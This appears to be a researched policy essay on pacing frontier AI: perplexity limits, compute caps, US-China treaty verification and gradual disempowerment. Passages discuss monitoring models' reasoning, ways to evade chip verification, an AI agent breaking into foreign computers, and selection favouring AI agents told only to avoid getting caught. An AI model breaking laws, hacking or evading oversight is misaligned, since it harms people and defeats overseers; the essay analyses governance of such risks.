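In OpenAI's statement of November 30, 2026, on keeping control of superintelligence, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all frontier developers agree to limit how far it may exceed people's abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer could pass each threshold only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether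 people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that careful companies don't fall behind.

They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it eight days earlier. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities p that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next:

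perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, and the square root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of this, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which in this example is about 1.39. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training data. OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the models that solved those problems. Pachocki expects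 more major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. A limit at 0.70 would therefore stop developers just before that range, but nobody would know which danger to prepare for.

An advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that the limit still applies if a company finds a way to train a better model with the same chips, because the model's score improves. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity "a natural metric" for pacing AI development.

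But companies can't easily compare their perplexity scores. Suppose two models predict the word "budgeting" equally well, each giving it a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into "budget" and "ing" and gives each piece a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) makes this objection in general terms. Microsoft's AI chief also says that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

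Companies could solve this problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to test their models on the same text. OpenAI uses private code that its rivals can't see, while a public text could end up in a model's training data. An outside evaluator could keep a secret collection of text and test every company's models on it, but the companies would first have to agree on what to include. A company that trained mostly on code would do well or badly depending on how much code the collection contained.

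Perplexity also measures only pretraining. As Pachocki acknowledges, a model can become more capable by reasoning in writing before it answers, without its perplexity improving (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and the later model could do far more. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit for years while its models became much more capable.

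Pachocki partly avoids this problem by basing his limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Developers would stay below the first limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to the programs that check a model's written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how to measure that milestone and who would verify it. Until OpenAI settles these questions, its progress on monitoring could determine when all developers may continue.

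### Thresholds or caps

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both support waiting periods, but Amodei would otherwise rely on thresholds, while the AI Futures Project would rely on compute caps. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but doubts that anyone can yet judge risk well enough to avoid disputes over each decision. In August, he and his colleagues had said that setting a maximum level of risk was their best guess at the ideal system. They also warned that this approach needed more preparation, and that a malicious or incompetent government could do more harm with it than with simpler rules.

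Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible. A cap will hold back work that a good safety case would have allowed if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, developers will pass thresholds on evidence that later turns out to be wrong. They also disagree about whether a slowdown by American companies alone would be enough, though Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI.

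Caps are the better choice for now because Astra is hard to test, and auditors can count chip-hours more reliably than they can judge whether a model is hiding something. As tests improve, thresholds should become more attractive because they hold back less harmless work. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, would combine caps and thresholds. The government would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources into safety work or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

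According to Leicht, limits on inputs such as computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, and Leicht sees a similar view in David Sacks's doubts about recursive self-improvement. So a cap on inputs could win support from people who would oppose Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI". But Leicht considers these limits fairly easy to game, which may be part of their appeal to companies.

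Safety gates, Leicht's name for standards a developer must meet before continuing, are much more open to dispute, because somebody has to decide which evidence is good enough. A direct limit on how much progress developers may make in a given period would avoid that dispute. It would also effectively ban runaway self-improvement, since any company that attempted it would break the limit. But officials would have to measure progress, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Leicht wants all three kinds of limit used in sequence, though he thinks practical constraints make most of them almost unworkable today.

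He also warns that politicians will act whether or not anyone has a good plan ready. If they become alarmed and have no better plan, they may shut down a laboratory or two or ban new models. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, he predicted that members of both parties would feel they had to act in the Congress that begins in 2027.

That may still be too late for some of these designs. Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could already require pacing with little preparation, but a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, because Congress would have to pass a law and fund and staff an agency, which would then need another one or two years to write its rules. The reader pointed out that the project's own model forecasts that AI will automate coding by about June 2028. Writing the limit into the statute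 would save time for a waiting period or a cap, but less for a safety case, because officials would still need experts to judge it.

### What people lose by waiting

Bostrom objects in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay also leads to deaths. Some opponents of superintelligence say that everyone will die if anybody builds it, and he answers that one could equally say everyone will die if nobody does. Without an extraordinary advance in medicine, most people alive today will die within a few decades, and the old and the very ill will die much sooner. He thinks a sound policy has to weigh the risk of building superintelligence against what it might do for these people.

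Defenders of pacing reply that a slowdown takes nothing away from people who use today's models. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, researchers could still use existing ones in medicine and science. A compute cap might even help current users, since companies would have more chips left to serve them. This only partly answers Bostrom, because the cure a particular patient needs may require a model that nobody has built.

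A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to save lives overall. About 60 million people die every year, or 5 million a month. Suppose superintelligence would either prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived or kill all 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a month's delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold falls to about 0.006 percentage points. Counting future generations lowers it further. These are small reductions, but a delay achieves them only if it gives researchers time to make the eventual system safer or to discover that they should not build it.

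## Binding rival countries: treaties and verification

A delay saves few lives if a rival country builds the same system on the original schedule. How much the United States could achieve by slowing down alone depends on how far ahead it is and how much Chinese developers rely on following it.

### Slowing down alone

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, because Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too. These companies train their models on the outputs of American ones (a practice called distillation), copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data a few months later at a much lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are 6 to 7 months behind the best American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work.

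The longer gap comes mostly from a calculation by IFP. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and past progress suggests that this gives them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that the Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead through distillation.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month gap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power. If every American developer did this, the country would give up nearly two doublings, or about six months, leaving a gap of about seven. If distillation still recovered half of that smaller gap, the United States would lead by three or four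 months. If it still recovered six and a half months, which is half of the original gap, the lead would almost vanish.

So the conclusion depends on how much Chinese companies would go on learning from a slower leader, and there is little evidence on this. The ratio of 16 is also uncertain. Parrack's ratio for the two countries as a whole was nine, which corresponds to about 10 months by the same rule. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power China has.

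Other errors would mean the American position is stronger than it appears. The 6-to-7-month figure is based on public release dates, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months to the lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But ideas still spread without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

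All of these estimates are in months. Lifland thinks safety will take many years of slowdown, which is longer than any plausible American lead. He wants an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Whether someone can do without a treaty therefore depends on whether they think safety needs one extra year of work or ten.

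### What a treaty would contain

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would sort training runs by the number of operations they use:

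- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model freely.

The ban starts at a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. It would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could own more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold.

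The treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI models more capable, with exceptions for specific uses such as self-driving cars. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If these measures failed, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a forbidden project. The halt could last decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they also describe smaller steps toward it.

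The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a different treaty, in a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The United States and China put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the greatest human experts, and delay superintelligence until about 2040. The plan also requires developers to publish their training methods. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan tries to make progress reversible, so that if the deal broke down, each country could use a kill switch to disable chips the other had added under it.

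Plan A calls for continued progress under a treaty because its writers doubt that the treaty would last. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the plan's text, notes that Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, in 2023, and that the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If negotiators expect a treaty to break down, they should make sure that countries use the time it provides.

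The United States and China would also have to agree on who gains from a deal. Astral Codex Ten suggests China might accept Plan A because it is behind, so an enforced tie would help it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that the terms that would attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The two governments would also have to decide who sets the capability thresholds and who inspects sites linked to the military.

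Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement in which countries handled disputes case by case would be much better than the present. That may be true, but the parties would have to decide together when to raise the ceiling, and a deadlock could end the deal.

### Checking that the other side complies

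Neither government would keep such a treaty without a way to check that the other was complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that companies use their declared chips as they claim, and that nobody is using undeclared chips.

The work would start with a register of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory. They would trace older ones through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. The smuggling figures are a reason for caution, because sales records show who bought a chip but not necessarily who has it now.

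Inspectors would then visit the declared data centers and compare the chips with the register. They would also need the right to make surprise visits to other sites, and could use satellite images and electricity records to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, since a picture of a building doesn't show what its computers are doing.

Inspectors could check what the computers are doing by comparing declared work with physical measurements. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, and sensors show that they ran at full power for a month, but the operator's declared jobs account for only 80 per cent of the operations. The undeclared 20 per cent is as much as 2,000 chips can do in a month. That is about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times the level at which MIRI's treaty bans training.

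An operator could also lie about a job, for example by describing a training run as customer service. Inspectors could catch this by repeating a small part of the job on computers that both sides trust and checking that the results match. They could also attach devices to the cables between chips and compare the traffic with the declared work, or rely on security features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues think all three methods could work but warn that a determined state could probably get around them until engineers solve several hard problems. For instance, someone could design code that passes the repeat test while doing something else. The AI Futures Project thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years.

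Governments could begin sooner with methods that rely on people, namely whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Suppose a secret project employs 200 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of telling a foreign government. If they act independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is about 87 per cent. With 20 people, it is about 18 per cent. But a state would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower.

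### How visible a hidden cluster would be

Suppose a government secretly collects 10,000 H100s. Each costs about $40,000 and draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. The table compares this cluster with a smaller and a larger one, again assuming 10¹⁵ useful operations per chip per second.

| Hidden chips | Cost of chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
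|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4 million | 0.14 megawatts | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | $400 million | 14 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | $4 billion | 140 megawatts | 3 hours | 12 days |

The largest cluster would be hard to hide. It needs as much electricity as a small city, with power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. The cluster of 10,000 uses about as much as 12,000 American homes, which is normal for a factory, so a government could hide it in one. Satellites probably wouldn't find it unless somebody had already said where to look. Even clusters that nobody is hiding are easy to miss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 clusters and estimated that these were only 10 to 20 per cent of the total.

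The chip register would be a better safeguard, but it might miss this cluster too. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of those, China could hide 30,000, enough for three such clusters.

How much this matters depends on the treaty. Under MIRI's rules, the hidden cluster could complete an illegal training run in little more than a day. Under Plan A, it would compete with legal data centers that have far more chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, assuming that progress continues to depend mainly on computing power.

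### When training needs fewer chips

Better methods weaken a treaty based on chips every year, just as they weaken the compute thresholds in national laws. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 16 chips today would take about five next year and less than one in three years. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about seven, which would normally take nearly two years.

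The coalition could lower its thresholds each year, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. MIRI's treaty therefore also restricts research into better methods. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Inspectors would interview them and check that approved training runs use only known techniques. The restriction would still be very hard to police, since a new algorithm can start as a few lines on paper. It would also stop scientists from pursuing ideas that might be useful and harmless.

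Plan A would have developers publish their research, so that outsiders can examine it and nobody gains a secret lead. But a hidden project could read the same publications. To limit this problem, Plan A would have most progress come from larger training runs, which a small hidden cluster cannot copy.

Secret training on ordinary devices is a more distant problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, too many for any government to use in secret. But if the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability fell by two-thirds every year, the share would drop to about a tenth of 1 per cent in four years.

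Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting to negotiate until the danger is obvious. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

### Three precedents

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the usual model. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that none has gone missing. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly at a site they had regularly visited. They had checked only what Iraq declared. States responded with a protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take environmental samples, but only in countries that accept it.

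Inspectors caught North Korea's violation in 1992, when their samples showed that the country had produced more plutonium than it had admitted. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with the alliances that protect countries without such weapons.

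The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has done better. It phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined it. A few companies made most of these chemicals and could soon sell substitutes. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it and pays poorer countries to comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Scientists could detect this breach by sampling the air in other countries, but air samples can't reveal a secret training run.

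The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union had helped sponsor it but built up a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the extent of the program only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. So a state can keep that many people quiet for more than a decade, despite the calculation about independent whistleblowers. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections, arguing that they would expose company secrets without catching cheaters.

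An AI treaty would have one of the nuclear treaty's great advantages, because it could control a scarce material that few factories make. But AI chips, like laboratory equipment, can be used for both permitted and forbidden work, so counting them would not be enough. Companies will also object, as the United States did in 2001, that inspections could expose confidential information. The methods that Baker and colleagues prefer are meant to address this by checking a model without showing it to the inspectors. Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol cheap to follow, but AI has no comparable substitutes, so a country that gave up more capable models would have to do without their benefits.

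### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Beijing complained of fearmongering that month, after Amodei's essay had said that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, as Pacing the Frontier reports.

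Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

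A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for pre-release testing of models, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

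Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this would not affect the competition over AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The same week, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The military agreement would be very hard to verify, because inspectors would need to see the software inside weapons. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, single out detailed rules for such weapons as facing severe political obstacles.

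Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks talks can help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. MIRI's staged plan for reaching its treaty also begins with confidence-building. But the two governments have announced no limit on how capable a model may become.

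Britain is trying a broader forum, the G20 group of large economies, which it leads in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists four aims: people should stay in control of AI systems, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should assess how companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit.

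The aims include no limit on the pace of development and no way to check on governments. They resemble the White House Accord more than a treaty, which may make them easier to sign. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain is putting the compact ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the compact fails, Britain will have lost a year in which it could have bound the developers that operate there.

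### The power of the enforcer

A treaty strong enough to stop every dangerous project could itself be dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to centralize chips, monitor training and keep track of researchers. Two governments would run the coalition they propose, at least at first. Each could restrain the other, but neither would have much reason to protect a third country or to stop the other from spying on its own scientists. An attack on a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could also start a war worse than many of the accidents the treaty is meant to prevent.

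Scher and colleagues reply that the present course concentrates power even more, because if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in history. That is a good argument against doing nothing, but it does not show that this treaty is safe enough. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, control by several countries and public reporting. Baker and colleagues would monitor only projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would leave nearly all researchers alone. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would affect many more people, including those in university laboratories.

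Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to those for controlled medicines, where factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections but most people notice nothing. It adds that the Trump administration already required chipmakers in January 2026 to verify their customers' identities and security. The comparison is fair for data centers today, but it would be less convincing if governments had to redesign or tax home computers, which is an option in Plan A if production grows enough.

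Deciding who can use a kill switch is harder. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. But if the United States and China both had to approve, a cheater could refuse. Plan A would eventually let either country halt the chips by itself, so either could also use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Negotiators could let one country order a halt of a few days and require a group of other countries to approve anything longer. This would limit the damage from a false alarm and prevent a cheater from blocking the response.

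Plan A would also ban new open-weight models after 2030, which would give the remaining developers more control over what people can use. To offset this, companies would have to publish their methods so that others with enough chips could build comparable models. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Astral Codex Ten is less optimistic, because a government could adopt the ban without the duty to publish. The treaty could guard against this by having the ban lapse in any country whose companies stop publishing.

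## Keeping institutions answerable to people as machines take over their work

Even if a treaty stopped every dangerous project, companies and governments could keep replacing people with the AI systems it allowed. This could happen without any machine disobeying or anyone breaking the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of where it could lead.

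### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If machines do the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
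4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and politics affects who makes money.
6. If all these systems drift away from people together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence their future, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

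Most of the argument rests on the claim that institutions depend on people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so most companies need people as workers, customers or both. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology has had to keep enough followers alive to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

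Competition rewards the institutions that give up human control first. Companies face the same pressure as the banks that automated their loans, and a government that relies on human planners and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In the worse one, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

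### A state that lives on AI companies

Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" when it is funded by oil or similar income and therefore depends less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to put many governments in that position.

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and purchases. Closing some of its colleges would save $5 billion a year but eventually make workers a tenth less productive. That would reduce tax revenue by about $8 billion a year, so even a finance minister who cares only about money would keep the colleges open.

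Twenty years later, AI companies do most of the work. The government now collects $150 billion, but only $10 billion comes from people. Closing the colleges still saves $5 billion but now costs only $1 billion in lost taxes. If a quarter of taxpayers refuse to pay in protest, the government loses $2.5 billion instead of the $20 billion it would once have lost. But if a company that supplies a third of the AI revenue threatens to leave, the government could lose about $47 billion. The country still holds elections, but the minister has much more reason to listen to the company.

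Voters might demand a basic income funded by taxes on AI. This would keep them fed, but they would rely more on the government just as it stopped depending on them and had less reason to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it fixes the economic problem by requiring people to trust the state more. If machines also did the work of the police, the government would no longer have to worry that officers would refuse to break up a protest.

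Norway is an important exception to the comparison with oil. It was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. It has remained one and saved much of the money in a public fund. Good institutions can evidently survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work, pay substantial taxes and serve in its army, so their government still depends on them in ways that it might not if AI took over their work.

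### Selection and automated trade

Two other arguments concern how AI systems themselves might come to serve people less, even if nobody intends it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure will tend to favor selfish AIs. "Selfish" here means behaving in ways that help a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. Natural selection can act on nonliving things too, as long as they vary, copy themselves or get copied, and differ in how well they spread.

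Suppose some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, and others tell them only to avoid getting caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it earns more and other companies copy it. If the ratio of the second kind to the first grows by 50 per cent a year, the second kind will go from 1 per cent of the market to more than half in twelve years.

But selection favors whatever the environment rewards, and people can change what it rewards. Dog breeders, for example, selected for animals that were good with people. If fines made lawbreaking agents less profitable than the others, the lawbreaking agents would start to disappear. Competition doesn't always reward dishonesty either, as one of El and Zou's models showed. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest where customers and regulators can't see what an agent does.

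Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, is more concerned with how automated companies would trade. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a "production web" that forms because fully automated companies make deals faster with each other. A human-run parts supplier might take two days to answer an order that an automated one answers in two seconds. Eventually an automated mine sells ore to an automated steelworks, which supplies a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. None of these companies needs human workers or customers, so none loses money if people become poor or sick. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) had earlier listed the economic displacement of humans among the social conditions that could make AI dangerous.

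In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, with most of that risk coming from decisions made between 2030 and 2040. The production web scenario is incomplete, because the mine and the factory have owners, who may want dividends to spend on themselves. The companies would form a fully closed loop only if the owners kept reinvesting everything or lost control of them. The companies would also need land, power and permits, which governments can refuse.

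### Four kinds of intervention

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring AI's influence, limiting it, strengthening human control, and aligning whole systems with human interests.

A national statistics office could ask, for example, 5,000 companies each year who decided on their hiring, investments and suppliers, and publish the share of decisions that AI systems made. It could also track how much money AI systems spend without supervision and how large a part they play in courts and lawmaking. A country could do this alone at little cost. The results would be hard to interpret, because a company may report a human decision whenever a manager clicks "approve", and nobody knows what level of automation is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes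 that people might not detect the loss of control until they had already given up authority. It suggests methods such as long-term studies that might reveal the trend earlier.

One proposal for limiting AI's influence is a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue, with the proceeds going to people and to jobs that keep them involved in important sectors. Suppose the tax costs a company $200 million a year, and the company could serve the same customers from abroad after spending $300 million on the move. It would recover that cost in 18 months. The government could tax sales to its own residents instead, so that moving would not avoid the tax, but customers would then pay part of it. Officials would also have to decide how much of a law firm's income counts as AI-generated when lawyers edit drafts written by AI.

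Governments could also require people to make certain decisions. A benefits office that decides a million claims a year and gives each one 30 minutes of an official's time needs about 300 officials, who would cost $25 million a year at $50 an hour. A country can adopt this rule alone because foreign rivals gain little from it. In air defense, the same rule could cause a country to lose a battle, so rivals need an agreement, like the one Trump and Xi reportedly reached on major military operations. The officials must also be willing to disagree with the software. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, an official who approves all its decisions will look competent. The office could guard against this by adding cases with known errors and checking who catches them.

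In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that people should keep some decisions even where machines would decide better, because people who stop deliberating lose the ability to do it. He would also give long-term planning institutions their own budgets, which legislators could change only by a supermajority. He accepts that this wastes money, since a government could not use those budgets in a crisis. In his simulation, people irreversibly lose the capacity to govern within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with ordinary safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. These figures only illustrate his argument, because they come from his own model and not from data about real governments.

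Citizens' assemblies are one way to strengthen human control. A government chooses residents by lot, gives them time to question experts, and asks them for recommendations. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Paying 100 members $200 a day for 20 days would cost $400,000, plus staff. For a country acting alone, delay is a bigger problem than the expense. Its assembly might spend six months considering whether to automate a port while a neighboring port goes ahead. An assembly also has no power over companies unless the government follows its advice. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that giving citizens more direct power would be enough, because a culture increasingly made by AI could change what citizens want.

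The last kind of intervention is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and influence in a society of many interacting people and machines. Sahoo makes a more concrete proposal for "firewalls", which would stop people and organizations from using power in one system to gain power in another. For instance, a country could bar companies from spending money on politics. Some investors might go elsewhere, and foreign companies could still reach voters online. In the United States, such a law would probably require a constitutional change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the government may not ban companies' independent political spending.

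Most of these measures set a country back much more if it has a rival. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. They also point out that companies will try harder to get around limits that cost them more, and so regard limits mostly as stopgaps.

### Using AI to bargain and oversee

People might lose less influence if they had machines working for them too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests and can keep up with automated competitors. For example, 500 tenants of the same landlord could each have a delegate that knows what the tenant cares about. The delegates could share this information and find that 400 tenants would sign a two-year lease if the rent were 5 per cent lower. They could then make the landlord a joint offer that would have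 taken volunteers months to organize.

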